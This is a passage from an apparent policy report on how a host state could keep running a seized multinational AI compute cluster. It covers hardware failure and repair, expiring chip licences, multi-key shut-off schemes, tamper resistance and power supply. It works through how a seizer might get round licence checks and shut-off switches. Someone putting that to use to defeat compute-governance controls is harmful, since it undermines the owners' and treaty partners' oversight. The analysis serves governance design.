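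A seizer that ran such a cluster as poorly as its owners did at first would lose 12 percentage points of availability. Wear that permanently disabled 2 percent of servers a month would take about six months to cause the same loss. The 12-point figure probably overstates the loss for a mature cluster, because many of the faults in Microsoft's new accelerators had no documentation or error codes.

### How long a 5 percent spare pool lasts

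Take a cluster of 100,000 GPUs in 12,500 servers, of which 5 percent, or 625, are spares. The pool runs out when the total number of working servers has fallen to 95 percent. The formula for usable capacity gives the time this takes:

t = −ln(0.95)/λ = 0.0513/λ

This assumes the spares fail at the same rate as the other servers. Spares that stay switched off until needed would last slightly longer.

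| Assumed permanent loss | Time until the pool runs out |
|---|---|
| 9% of GPUs a year, and staff move good GPUs between servers | 206 days |
| 9% of GPUs a year, and each dead GPU puts its whole server out of use | 26 days |
| 2% of servers a month | 77 days |
| 5% of servers a month | 30 days |
| Every hardware interruption in Meta's 32,000-GPU job destroys a server | 29 days |

If 2 percent of servers failed each month, the 2 to 6 percent that cloud providers hold in reserve would last one to three months. The cluster would then shrink gradually, at the same rate as its servers failed. After a year it would have about 9,800 working servers, or 83 percent of the 11,875 that the owners had used for work.

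A host that planned ahead could buy more spares. To keep all 11,875 servers running for a year at the same loss rate, it would need about 2,900, more than four times the pool in the example. The other owners would notice if the cluster's operator ordered that many, but they might not if the host bought the servers separately and stored them elsewhere.

### Making one good server from several bad ones

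The first two rows of the table assume the same number of dead GPUs, but the pool lasts eight times longer when staff cannibalize broken servers for parts. A server with one dead GPU out of eight still has seven good ones, which can repair the next seven servers that each lose a GPU. The cluster therefore loses only one of every eight servers that fail this way.

If 9 percent of GPUs failed in a year, only 48 percent of the servers would still have all eight working, so an operator that used only intact servers would have about 6,000 left. It could keep about 11,400 complete by moving working GPUs between servers, but it would have to transplant about 20 a day, and every transplant would have to work.

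The physical work of repair is not especially difficult. Lenovo's *ThinkSystem SR780a V3 GPU 水迴路維修手冊*, a public service manual in Chinese for a water-cooled server with H100 or H200 GPUs, explains how to replace the cooling plates and the board that carries the GPUs. It calls for two people, a lift that can bear 181 kilograms, ordinary screwdrivers, alcohol wipes, and fresh kits of the soft materials that conduct heat from the chips to the cooling plates. The kits cost little compared with a GPU, but a seizer would need a stock of them or a substitute.

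Cannibalization helps less when most servers fail for the same reason, because the part that runs out first sets the rate at which the cluster shrinks. At IBM, the most common cause of server crashes was the board that holds the GPUs, so good boards would be the scarce part. As an invented example, suppose that of every 100 dead servers, 60 had a bad board and 40 had some other fault. Staff could move the 40 good boards into 40 of the servers with bad ones, leaving 60 dead instead of 100. The monthly loss would fall from 2 percent to 1.2 percent, and the spare pool would last a little over four months.

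Some work can continue without any repair. *ReviveMoE*, from Huawei, describes how to keep a trained model running after one accelerator fails permanently. It applies to models made of many smaller networks, called experts, only a few of which process any given piece of text. The system removes the failed accelerator, moves its requests to others and uses spare copies of the lost experts. If there are no copies, it can load the experts onto another accelerator or run without them. In tests with DeepSeek V3, losing one in 32 experts barely affected accuracy. Recovery took about 10 seconds, compared with 83 for a full restart. The method does not yet handle the loss of a whole server, but it suggests that a seizer could keep answering users' requests on a cluster with many failed chips.

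Training too can run on fewer GPUs if the software allows it. Training with the method of Salpekar and colleagues ran at the expected speed on 11 of its 12 groups of GPUs.

### The Chinese repair trade

Nvidia's most powerful chips in China have already experienced something like a loss of vendor support. The United States banned exports of the A100 and H100 to China in September 2022, and Nvidia cannot legally repair or replace restricted chips there. Many of these chips reached China anyway, and some have since run around the clock for years.

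BNN Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that an independent repair trade for AI chips had grown to about a dozen specialist companies. One had repaired gaming GPUs for 15 years and moved into AI chips in late 2024. It was fixing up to 500 a month, at 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) each, and advertised a test room with space for 256 servers. Another said it could repair up to 200 a month, and charged about 10 percent of a GPU's original price. The companies repaired fans, diagnosed memory and circuit-board faults, and replaced broken parts.

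By their own account, those two small firms could together handle up to 700 chips a month. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs, one of the world's larger ones, would produce about 750 broken GPUs a month at a 9 percent annual failure rate, so the firms could take in nearly all of them. But neither firm gave a success rate or said how long the repaired chips lasted.

An Nvidia spokesperson told Reuters that using restricted products without the company's support was "a nonstarter, both technically and economically." But Nvidia has a commercial reason to discourage unofficial repair, and its customers in China were evidently paying for such repairs. Repair also looks economical. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. At the later price, a repaired GPU would earn back the first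 firm's fee in 25 to 50 days, before electricity and other costs.

More recent reporting shows these workshops reusing individual components. Gamers Nexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), based on visits to repair shops and traders in China, found technicians salvaging chips from dead circuit boards and fitting cards with more memory than Nvidia's own versions have. Tom's Hardware's *Leaked video exposes how industrial-scale Chinese factories are dismantling RTX 5090s* describes production lines that remove the processor and memory chips from new gaming cards and solder them onto boards designed for servers. The outlet guesses that factories convert thousands of cards a day.

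Experience repairing gaming cards carries over only partly to AI chips. A technician can remove and replace the memory chips on a gaming card because they sit separately on the circuit board. The high-bandwidth memory of an H100 is inside the same package as the processor, and replacing it takes equipment closer to that of a chip factory. Memory was the leading cause of interruptions in Meta's recent training job. Independent shops can probably save many GPUs with faulty boards, fans or power circuits, but far fewer with failed memory.

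Hardware that can't be repaired can be replaced on the grey market. *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (The Business Times, November 2026) reported that a data center in China had installed a GB300 NVL72, so restricted hardware can arrive by the rack as well as by the chip. Price is a bigger obstacle. In 2025, Chinese traders wanted more than 3 million yuan, or about $418,000, for a server with eight B200 GPUs. If a cluster of 12,500 servers lost 2 percent in a month, replacing those 250 servers would cost more than $100 million. A rich state could afford that for a while, but it would be competing for the chips with every other buyer.

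China is an unusually good place to repair electronics. A host without a similar industry would have to ship its broken parts to a country that has one. The repair trade in Shenzhen took more than two years after the ban to grow to its 2025 size, but a seizer could use the existing workshops, if China allowed it, instead of waiting for its own to develop.

### What happens to the software

Software that depends on a computer elsewhere can stop within minutes of a cut-off. The most important example is a cloud company's control system, which checks who users are and assigns machines to them. Some commercial programs need permission from an online licence server, although customers can often run one on their own premises. An attestation service checks remotely that a machine has approved hardware and software, and a data owner may require that check before releasing the keys to its encrypted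 files. Remote diagnosis also ends, because the vendor's engineers no longer read the cluster's error logs.

The installed firmware and drivers keep working. A GPU without an expiring licence doesn't contact its manufacturer when it starts, so the cluster can run the same programs the day after a seizure as the day before. A seizer that wants to finish a training run already in progress may need no new software.

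China's experience is weaker evidence about software than about hardware, because operators of banned GPUs there could still download Nvidia's public drivers and learn from users in other countries. A seizer might keep the same access, since suppliers cannot easily block one government from public downloads.

Losing software updates harms a cluster gradually. New models may require newer programming libraries, which may require newer drivers. Unpatched security flaws also accumulate. A seizer can disconnect the cluster from the internet, but then it can't easily use the machines to serve customers. If the cluster stays connected, outsiders, including the intelligence services of the states that lost the cluster, can use the flaws to break in.

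Faults that only the manufacturer can correct are a more direct threat to capacity. Dell's *PowerEdge:XE9680*, a support note for an eight-GPU server, describes GPUs that vanish from the system. Cutting and restoring the power may bring them back, and the fault can move from one slot to another. Dell's remedy is new firmware that improves the signal on the server's internal connections. An operator without it might discard undamaged GPUs. In May 2026, the note listed the corrected firmware for the H100 and H200 but marked it as still to be determined for the H800 and H20, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market.

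New chips bring more of these problems. During the *SIGMA* project, Microsoft's engineers took four days to find a numerical error that occurred in a basic training routine when they used the chip vendor's own software. Two other training failures, caused by the model's design and training settings, took 11 and 14 days to diagnose, and the second wasted 15 days of training. A seizer would face such delays without the vendor's help, but mostly when it tried something new rather than continuing to train a model that was already training well.

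Hidden faults are common even on established hardware. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* cites a ByteDance system with 9,600 GPUs that had 38,236 explicit failures over three months and another 5,948 with no clear error signal. The system still spent 97 percent of its time on useful training, but ByteDance had its own engineers and tools to trace the faults. A seizer without such engineers and tools would find the silent failures hardest to deal with, because it would first have to notice that something was wrong.

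### Bought servers and a cloud company's own chips

A host could take over a cluster of purchased Nvidia servers more easily than one built from a cloud company's own chips, because Nvidia servers are standard products that thousands of engineers outside the company have worked with. Manufacturers publish repair manuals, and free software can assign jobs and monitor the machines. If the owners change or withhold the passwords, a host with physical access can usually reset the servers and reinstall the system. The host would still lose any files the owners had encrypted, perhaps including the models it hoped to capture. It would also need skilled people to rebuild the network configuration, which would probably take weeks for a large cluster.

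Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips are different because each company designs the chip, much of the surrounding hardware and the control software to work together. The control software may run partly in another country, and security chips in the servers check the firmware at startup, which makes it hard for a host to substitute its own firmware. The host might therefore be unable to start a job even on working accelerators. An independent repair trade like Shenzhen's is also unlikely to exist for chips that rarely leave their maker's buildings.

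Whether a cluster runs on bought servers or a cloud company's own chips could matter more to a seizer than any of the hardware failure rates. Bought servers decline gradually over months or years without their vendors, but a cluster of a cloud company's own chips could be useless on the first day without that company. The host would then have to solve a difficult software problem before wear mattered. It isn't clear how long that would take, because no government is known to have tried it with a large AI cluster. A host could shorten the work by secretly copying control software or recruiting the company's engineers beforehand.

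An open-source program that anyone can copy managed the *SIGMA* cluster's jobs, but the machines were rented from Azure, and Azure's internal systems determined which physical machine did the work.

### Local staff, and what AI systems could do for them

A data center already employs local people to replace drives, cables and power supplies. The engineers who write the control software or interpret unfamiliar faults may work in another country, and they would be the hardest to replace. SemiAnalysis's calculator gives a sense of how much output a weaker team would lose. Its example settings for a cluster of 5,184 GPUs imply that a top-tier provider loses 13.5 percent of potential output to failures and spare capacity, while a second-tier provider loses 28.4 percent. These figures are a commercial tool's assumptions, not measurements of actual clusters. If they are roughly right, replacing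 an excellent team with a mediocre one would cut useful output by about a sixth, which would still leave a seized cluster worth running.

Automation reduces the number of experts a seizer needs. Microsoft's software resolved 43 percent of hardware failures in the *SIGMA* cluster without human help in March 2025 and 98 percent by July. Much of this relied on fixed rules for known faults, but a language model handled some of the unfamiliar ones. It compared readings from different machines until it found a faulty one. Another AI system then wrote a detection rule and tested it on past data, so the software could catch the same fault next time. The project also built a staff chatbot that answered 88 percent of 90 test questions correctly, up from 46 percent for its predecessor.

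Language models have improved considerably since then, so the 2025 figures probably understate how much they could now help a seizer. The seizer could run an openly available model on the seized machines without a foreign company's permission. The model could explain error logs, write missing management tools and guide a technician through an unfamiliar repair. It would work less well with a new type of chip whose internal documents had never been public. It also couldn't manufacture a memory chip, and the server might reject any firmware fix that lacked the manufacturer's digital signature.

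Joint ownership makes it easier for the host to staff a cluster after seizing it. A founding state would expect some of its engineers to help run a cluster on its soil, and after a year or two they would know most of what a seizer needed to know. The other owners could reserve the most sensitive jobs for foreign staff, but they would have to persuade the host to accept a facility that its citizens were not allowed to understand.

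## Expiring licences and shared shut-off switches

A host with trained staff and a good stock of spares could keep a cluster of purchased servers useful for a year or more after a cut-off. Owners who want it to stop sooner have to build the dependence into the chips. The most developed method is an expiring licence that someone outside the host state must keep renewing. If the chips held seven days' worth of permission when renewals ended, usable capacity would fall to zero after a week of work. Without the licence, a cluster losing 2 percent of its servers a month would still have more than 99 percent of them after that week.

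A licence would also make the cut-off easier to carry out, because letting it expire doesn't damage the chips, which sit idle until the owners renew it. In most versions, the owners don't have to agree to stop the cluster, because it stops if they do nothing.

### The 2024 firmware design

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a minimal version in detail. The design is meant to make smuggled chips useless, so a government regulator would issue the licences. For a jointly owned cluster, the owners could issue them instead. If the chips have certain common security features, the manufacturer could add the licence check through a firmware update, without new hardware.

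Each licence is a small file for one chip. It contains the chip's identity, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work. The issuer signs the file with a private key, a secret number that only the issuer has. The chip holds the matching public key, which can check a signature but can't produce one. The chip then goes through these steps:

1. At start-up, the chip checks that its manufacturer signed the firmware, so that an operator can't simply load a version without the licence check.
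2. It searches its memory for an unused licence. The licence must name this chip, carry a higher number than any licence the chip has used before, state a plausible allowance and have a genuine signature.
3. If there is no such licence, the chip reports an error and does no computing.
4. If there is one, the chip permanently records the licence number, which prevents reuse, and adds the allowance to a counter.
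5. The counter falls with each clock cycle. At zero, the chip stops and returns to step 2.

To renew, the operator sends the chips' identities to the issuer and loads the new licences that come back. Petrie notes that this exchange could be done by email. The chips themselves never need an internet connection, which is why the scheme is called offline licensing. His sample licence allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, which an H100 running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up in just under seven days.

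Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take about three months and that a sturdier version would take six. From Nvidia's public documentation he inferred that the H100 already had the necessary security features. He could not tell how much protected memory it had left for recording used licences, but guessed that a chip might have tens or hundreds of spare bits. If each licence used up one bit, and the chip had 100 to last five years, the average licence would have to cover about 18 days. He also described a way to avoid this limit, in which the chip generates a new random request whenever it needs permission and accepts only a reply to that request.

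### How long the permission should last

The owners decide how much authorized work to leave with the chips, which limits how long a seizer can run them at full speed. A host that could choose when to seize the chips would do so just after a delivery of licences. If the chips then held enough licences for seven days at full speed, the host would get those seven days, plus whatever its stockpiled licences allowed. Running the chips slowly would make the licences last longer but would not produce more work. Petrie suggests preventing stockpiling by requiring operators to prove, with signed reports from the chips, that they have used their old licences before they receive new ones.

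The same allowance protects an honest operator when renewal fails. A broken cable, a cyberattack on the issuer or a clerical mistake would stop the cluster if the permission ran out before anyone fixed the problem. But if the owners lengthen the allowance so that the cluster can survive another day of disruption, they also give a seizer another day of computing. With a one-day allowance, a seizer would get very little, but a two-day network failure would shut the cluster down. A three-month allowance would outlast almost any accident, but it might also be long enough for everything the seizer wanted to do.

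Owners can at least avoid wasting the allowance by topping it up to seven days every day, which lets the cluster survive a six-day disruption whenever it starts. Delivering seven days of permission once a week can give a seizer just as much, but the cluster stops at once if a disruption begins right before a delivery.

In the 2024 design, a chip that loses power also loses the rest of its current licence, because storing the remainder securely would require better memory. A seizer would therefore have to keep the power on without interruption or use stored licences. An honest operator would also need a new licence after every reboot, although software could load one automatically if any were in storage.

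### Building the check into the chip

A firmware check relies on a few security components, so a flaw in one of them could defeat it. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes spreading the check across thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, on each chip. Each block controls a simple but essential operation, such as sending data in the right direction, and allows it only with a current licence. To use the chip without permission, someone would have to disable most of the blocks while leaving the surrounding circuits intact. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5 percent of the 80 billion transistors on a chip like the H100.

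Every block generates its own random number and accepts only a licence the issuer has signed for that number, which makes it hard to save up licences. The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, so a cluster that lost both electricity and communications would stay off until it could reach the issuer again, even if licences normally lasted for weeks.

Petrie's calculations assume 1,000 blocks per chip and two licences per block each day. For a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, the issuer would have to supply 200 million licences a day, or about 2,300 a second. Computers can handle this easily, but the licensing service would be another point of failure.

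*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a more ambitious device, in which a tamper-proof enclosure holds the AI chip and a second processor that checks how the chip is used. The device could do more than switch the chip on or off. For example, it could limit the total computing that goes into one model. Early versions would probably have to be less secure and enforce simpler rules.

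Enclosures would also affect repair. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, warn that sealed hardware could keep staff from maintaining chips and that false tamper alarms could interrupt training. If false alarms disabled one chip in 1,000 each year (an invented rate), a cluster of 100,000 would lose 100 chips, few compared with ordinary failures. Losing access for maintenance could matter more. O'Gara and colleagues also describe components that check one another's identities and won't work in new combinations. That would block cannibalization, which made the spare pool last eight times longer in the earlier example. Even if a seizer got past the licence, its cluster might wear out faster than one built from ordinary servers. The owners would face the same risk unless the manufacturer could approve replacement parts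 quickly.

Petrie estimated in 2024 that a sturdier, hardware-based version of licensing would take two to four years to reach the market, so a cluster built before then could have only the firmware version.

### Forethought's switches

Forethought's plan would give the leadership of every founding member access to shut-off switches, to guard against a defection by the United States, which would host half the computing power. The United States might, for example, take full control of the data centers once the project has created AGI. For the same reason, the project would encrypt the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and divide them among the founding members, two-thirds of whom would have to agree before the weights could be decrypted.

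Forethought does not say how the switches would work, and its draft treaty specifies how computing power is divided but has no clause on switches. The mechanism matters a great deal after a seizure, because a switch that waits for a remote command depends on a connection that the host now controls. Petrie (2025) points out that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to chips that are shielded and offline. An expiring licence needs no such signal, and a host that cuts the connection also stops receiving renewals. The founders would therefore need licences, or something else that stops the cluster by default, for the switches to work against a host that had prepared.

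The United States would also have to accept shared shut-off switches. In a footnote to the version of the plan posted as *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, Forethought concedes that it plausibly would not. Forethought suggests a milder variant in which each founder owns a fixed share of all the GPUs and can destroy that share if it believes others are breaking the agreement. A founder that did so wrongly would destroy only its own property. But this variant might not do much to stop a seized cluster from running. Forethought would give the United States 52 percent of the project's equity and the eight other founders 15 percent between them. If they owned GPUs in the same proportions, the eight together could destroy only 15 percent of them.

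### Who should hold the keys

Suppose each of the nine founders has a key and the chips accept a licence renewal only if at least *k* founders sign it. Any *k* founders can keep the cluster running, and any 10 − *k* can stop it by refusing to sign. The host is one of the founders and would presumably sign renewals for a cluster it had seized, so it would need signatures from only *k* − 1 others.

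| Renewal rule | Who could stop the cluster wrongly | Who could block a justified stop after a seizure |
|---|---|---|
| One key holder | The key holder | The key holder, or anyone able to coerce it |
| All nine must sign, so any one can shut the cluster off | Any one founder | Nobody, unless all eight others sign with the host |
| Six of nine must sign | Any four founders | The host and five others |
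| Five of nine must sign | Any five founders | The host and four others |
| Any one founder can renew | Only all nine together | The host alone |

A single key holder can act quickly but is useless if the host controls it. This problem can arise even when the founders share the licence keys, because the chip manufacturer has its own key for signing firmware. Petrie warns in the 2024 paper that whoever controls the manufacturer's key can make altered firmware look legitimate. If the United States seized a cluster of Nvidia chips on its own soil, it might order Nvidia, an American company, to sign firmware that omits the licence check. The 2025 design builds the public keys into the circuit, so new firmware could not replace them.

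Forethought proposes a shut-off that any one member could use. It is the strongest rule against a seizure and the easiest to abuse. A founder could threaten to stop every data center in a quarrel about trade or votes. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, identify a worse possibility. A state that had secretly found a way around the shut-off on its own chips could refuse to sign for everyone else's. It would keep its own computing power while its partners lost theirs, so the shut-off would reward a seizure.

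To avoid this, Aarne and Petrie would require more agreement to change the rules than to keep the chips running. Every approving state would have to sign an update to the rules, and each update would expire after a set time, such as three months. If the states could not agree on the next update, a majority could extend the current one. But with only three approvers, two could combine to make demands of the third. Major states may also refuse any system in which the others could outvote them.

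Majority renewal seems the best compromise for a jointly owned cluster, provided the host can't easily find allies. Under the five-of-nine rule, no single founder can stop the cluster, but a host with four allies can keep it running. Requiring six signatures would make it harder to keep the cluster running, but easier to stop it wrongfully. The owners could also exclude the host's key for the cluster on its own territory and require signatures from five of the other eight founders, so the host would have to persuade five founders instead of four.

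The founders would have to count signatures by state, not by equity, because the United States could otherwise use its 52 percent of the votes to renew the licence on its own. The last rule in the table also fails if a founder seizes the cluster. Aarne and Petrie describe it as protection against abuse, because governments could disable someone's chips only by consensus, but a host that held one of the keys could renew its own licence indefinitely.

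Founders may disagree about what counts as a justified stop. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) lists offline licensing among the tools for a "pause button" that would halt the training of dangerously powerful AI worldwide. Some founders might want to use their keys for such a pause even without a seizure. A host worried about foreign shut-off switches would want the treaty to specify whether this is allowed.

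Aarne and Petrie suggest limiting the damage of a wrongful shut-off by having chips fall back, when their licence expires, to a restricted mode that can run small jobs but not take part in large-scale training. This would reassure a host, but it would also let a seizer do some of what it wanted, such as run a modest finished model. Aarne and Petrie expect the mode to be very difficult to build into early versions.

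### A seizer with the hardware in hand

All of these rules work only if the chips still follow them after the host takes possession. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish three kinds of adversary. The mildest spends little and fears discovery, the next spends heavily but still wants to stay hidden, and an "openly adversarial" one spends very heavily and doesn't care whether it is discovered. A state that has seized a data center belongs in the last group.

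Most licensing proposals address an easier problem. Petrie's firmware design is for smuggled and stolen chips, and he acknowledges that it is "not fully secure" against physical attack. He hopes that such attacks would be expensive and hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. The stronger 2025 design is meant primarily to stop a secret non-state project with about $1 billion. Petrie treats stopping a state that openly tries to unlock chips it holds as a separate and more ambitious problem. Such a state might have helped design or manufacture the chips, and it might know of unpublished weaknesses in the cryptography.

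A seizure also removes some of the protection that these proposals count on. Petrie recommends surprise inspections for signs of tampering, and Aarne and Petrie doubt that tamper protection could be fully trusted without some supervision. Once the host controls the building, nobody can inspect it, and the risk of leaving evidence of tampering no longer deters the host, because it has already broken the agreement openly.

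O'Gara and colleagues distinguish tamper-proof hardware, which no relevant adversary can defeat, from tamper-resistant hardware, which is too expensive for some adversaries to defeat, but not all. Nobody has yet shown that an AI accelerator can be tamper-proof against a major state. Much of the research on physical protection concerns smart cards and other low-power devices, while AI chips draw hundreds of watts and need heavy cooling. Some of the tools for attacking chips are getting cheaper, but chips are also becoming more complex and their features smaller, which makes particular circuits harder to find and alter.

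A host that seizes a cluster also has plenty of time to defeat these controls. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which supports chips that need regular signatures to keep operating, says that firmware measures "are not intended to achieve perfect security" and expects security to improve as newer chips replace older ones. O'Gara and colleagues likewise argue that frequent replacement limits the damage, since attackers have to start again with each generation. But a seized cluster gets no new chips or security updates, so the host can keep trying to break the same design for as long as it likes. It could also have started years before the seizure, using chips of the same type bought legally.

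Exploiting a flaw common to all the chips could restore the whole cluster almost at once, but physically unlocking them one by one would be slow. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the host had 100 teams and each took a full day to unlock a chip. It would have 9,000 working chips after 90 days, and all 100,000 after about two years and nine months. Usable capacity would fall to zero when the licence ran out and then climb as the work went on, whereas neglect would reduce it gradually. Petrie's thousands of blocks are meant to force the host to work chip by chip, and he suggests putting several different designs on the same chip so that no single discovery defeats them all.

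Owners can't verify such a delay the way they can measure failures in service. They could pay independent researchers to attack sample chips, as Petrie proposes, but a failure to break the chips would not show what a government could do in secret. A sensible estimate of how long a firmware licence would delay a major power would therefore allow for a delay close to zero. The licence might hold for much longer against a state with little expertise in chips, which would also have more trouble with repairs.

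### Nvidia's objections and the Chip Security Act

In August 2025, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, publicly denied that the company's GPUs contained kill switches and argued that they never should. Chinese regulators had just questioned the company about suspected backdoors in its H20 chip. Reber wrote that a built-in switch would be a permanent weakness that hackers could exploit and would damage trust in American technology. He cited the Clipper chip, an American encryption device from the 1990s that gave the government a way to listen in. He did not object to optional software that the user controls, like the feature that erases a lost phone.

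Research on licensing partly addresses this. O'Gara and colleagues also discuss the Clipper chip, but conclude that any new mechanism needs strong built-in protection against government abuse. Petrie's 2025 design keeps only a public key on the chip, so taking a chip apart reveals no secret that would unlock or disable others. There are also commercial precedents. Intel sells licences that unlock functions on some of its chips, and in 2021 Nvidia restricted cryptocurrency mining on some of its own. A shared licence is also quite different from a secret backdoor, because all the owners know about it and control it together.

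Reber is still right that the switch creates a new way for things to go wrong. Petrie himself warns that an attacker who destroyed every copy of the signing keys would permanently disable the chips, and that one who stole enough keys could issue unlimited licences. He recommends keeping backups in several countries and requiring several parties to sign. These measures reduce both risks but make the system more complicated to run.

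American legislation has concentrated on finding chips. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, is meant to stop chip smuggling to China. According to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, chipmakers would have to track advanced AI processors and tell the government if they suspected any had reached prohibited users. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company statements and location signals from the chips as possible methods, none of which would stop a chip from working.

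A location signal works by timing a chip's reply to a server at a known place. The server sends a challenge, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is no more than about 1,500 kilometres away. After a seizure, the check would usually confirm that the cluster was still where its owners had built it. It could reveal that the host had moved chips, but only if the host let them reply. The Act might still make licensing easier later, because location checks and licensing both need chips that can store secrets their operators can't read.

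The industry has given conflicting accounts of whether tracking would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor of the Act, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could do the tracking. Newsroom America noted that Nvidia did not respond when reporters asked about this. Later that month, Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud providers outside the United States to use its location-tracking technology.

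By then the Senate had included the Act in its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). In early December, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to put it in the final version, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Both chambers still had to pass the bill, but Congress has passed one every year for half a century.

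## Power: when outsiders control the supply and when the host does

A cluster stops as soon as it loses electricity, even if its chips work and are licensed to run. Cutting the power would be the quickest way to make a seized cluster useless, and would need no special hardware. But the host state usually controls the supply, because the lines and substations are on its territory and its government can decide who goes without power in a shortage. Unless the owners use force, as Iran did against Amazon's Gulf data centers in March 2026, they can cut the power only if part of the supply is outside the host's control.

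If the cluster runs on the national grid, outsiders probably can't cut off its power. The host was already supplying it before the seizure, so it needs no extra electricity, and if the grid runs short it can disconnect other customers. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study of where companies build data centers, notes that officials in the United Arab Emirates can direct state-owned utilities to give AI infrastructure priority. Utilities in most other countries must go through regulators and connection queues, but those procedures would hardly restrain a government that had just seized the cluster.

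Other arrangements give outsiders more control.

| Power supply | Who can cut it | How soon the cluster would stop | How the host could respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| National grid | The host | It would keep running, unless the whole grid depends on imports | Give the cluster priority over other users |
| Line from a neighbouring country, with no local connection | The neighbour | At once, apart from backup power | Connect the cluster to its own grid |
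| On-site gas plant, domestic gas | The host | Only when the plant wears out, probably after years | Repair the turbines or connect to the grid |
| On-site gas plant, imported gas | The exporter, or a country the pipeline crosses | Within days, once any stored gas runs out | Divert gas from other users, buy it elsewhere or connect to the grid |
| Backup generators | Whoever delivers the diesel, usually a local company | Within hours or days | Refill the tanks |

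Crimea shows how fast a cross-border cut works. Russia annexed the peninsula in 2014, but it depended on electricity from mainland Ukraine. In the autumn of 2015, activists blew up pylons in Ukraine's Kherson Region and left Crimea almost entirely without power, according to The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet. Russia's long-term solution was to build two gas-fired plants on the peninsula, the first of which began continuous production in October 2018. A drawback of cross-border supply is that anyone who can reach a pylon can stop it, as these activists did without acting as the line's owners.

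### How much gas a gigawatt needs

An on-site gas plant frees the cluster from the grid but needs a constant flow of fuel. Suppose a plant produces 1 gigawatt (GW) around the clock and turns 40 percent of the energy in its gas into electricity:

- Electricity produced in a day: 1 GW × 24 hours = 24 gigawatt-hours
- Energy needed from gas: 24 ÷ 0.40 = 60 gigawatt-hours, or 216 million megajoules
- Volume of gas, at about 38 megajoules per cubic metre: 5.7 million cubic metres a day

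A more efficient plant would burn less gas. GE (2011) gave an efficiency of 55.9 percent for units it was supplying to a power station in Siberia, and a plant that efficient would burn about 4.1 million cubic metres a day. A cluster also rarely draws its full rated power. Epoch AI, a research group, assumes that a cluster with 1 GW of computing equipment needs 14 percent more power for cooling and other overheads, and that average use is 71 percent. Such a cluster would draw about 0.81 GW on average, and the less efficient plant would burn 4.6 million cubic metres a day to supply it.

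If all the gas came from abroad and the host had none in storage, the cluster would stop soon after the exporter cut off the supply. A 30-day reserve at full output would be about 170 million cubic metres. Liquefying the gas would shrink it to roughly a six-hundredth of that volume, but it would still fill more than one ordinary gas tanker ship. The other owners would notice tanks of that size beside the data center, but the host could keep the reserve anywhere in its gas network. It could also make the reserve last twice as long by running half the chips.

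An exporter would have trouble cutting off gas to the cluster alone. If the cluster used 5 percent of the country's gas, the host could divert that much from factories and homes, so the exporter would have to stop nearly all of the country's supply before the cluster ran short. The cluster would be easier to cut off if its gas came through a pipeline that served nothing else. The Modern War Institute, a research center at West Point, describes a plan for a campus in Utah with a dedicated pipeline feeding a 9 GW power station. If such a pipeline started in another country, its owner could close it without cutting off anyone else, and the host would need time to lay a connection to its own gas network.

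Data centers typically also have backup generators, but these can't run a large cluster for long without fuel deliveries. At the same 40 percent efficiency, 1 GW of diesel generators would burn about 6 million litres a day, enough to fill some 200 road tankers. A host with its own refineries could supply that much for a while, but training a model this way would be expensive.

### Waiting for turbines and transformers

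A host with plenty of fuel still depends on gas turbines, which few companies make. A Siemens Energy sales executive said in April that the company had sold out its production and was filling orders for 2030 and 2031 (Argus, *Data centers drive US gas turbine backlog*, 2026). In July the head of Mitsubishi Power's business in Europe, the Middle East and Africa put industry delivery times at five years (S&P Global, *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand*, 2026). Jaffe reported in August that GE Vernova, the third big manufacturer, had 116 GW of orders waiting and was scheduling deliveries for 2031 (*Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars*, 2026).

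Reported waiting times vary. S&P Global reported that another Siemens Energy executive told investors the company was booked only until fiscal 2028, although slots for the next two years were filling quickly. Smaller machines are available sooner, and some data centers run on engines that once powered Boeing 767s, according to Tom's Hardware.

Large transformers are also hard to replace, because manufacturers build each one to order. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the average wait in North America at more than two years and the longest at five, compared with one year before the pandemic. A seizer under embargo would have to wait longer or find a manufacturer willing to ignore it.

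These delays make a loss last longer, but they don't make it more likely. If a site had ten large transformers, each with a 1 percent chance of failing in a year (an invented rate), it would have about a 10 percent chance of losing at least one in the first year. The loss might last for the rest of the cluster's useful life, but it would take away only a tenth of the power, and a single spare would probably prevent it. So the owners can't expect transformer failures to reduce the cluster's power much unless the host damages its own equipment.

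The delays matter more if outsiders have already cut the supply. A host that lost a cross-border line could not quickly replace it with a new gas plant, and if it lacked a suitable substation, it might wait years for the transformers.

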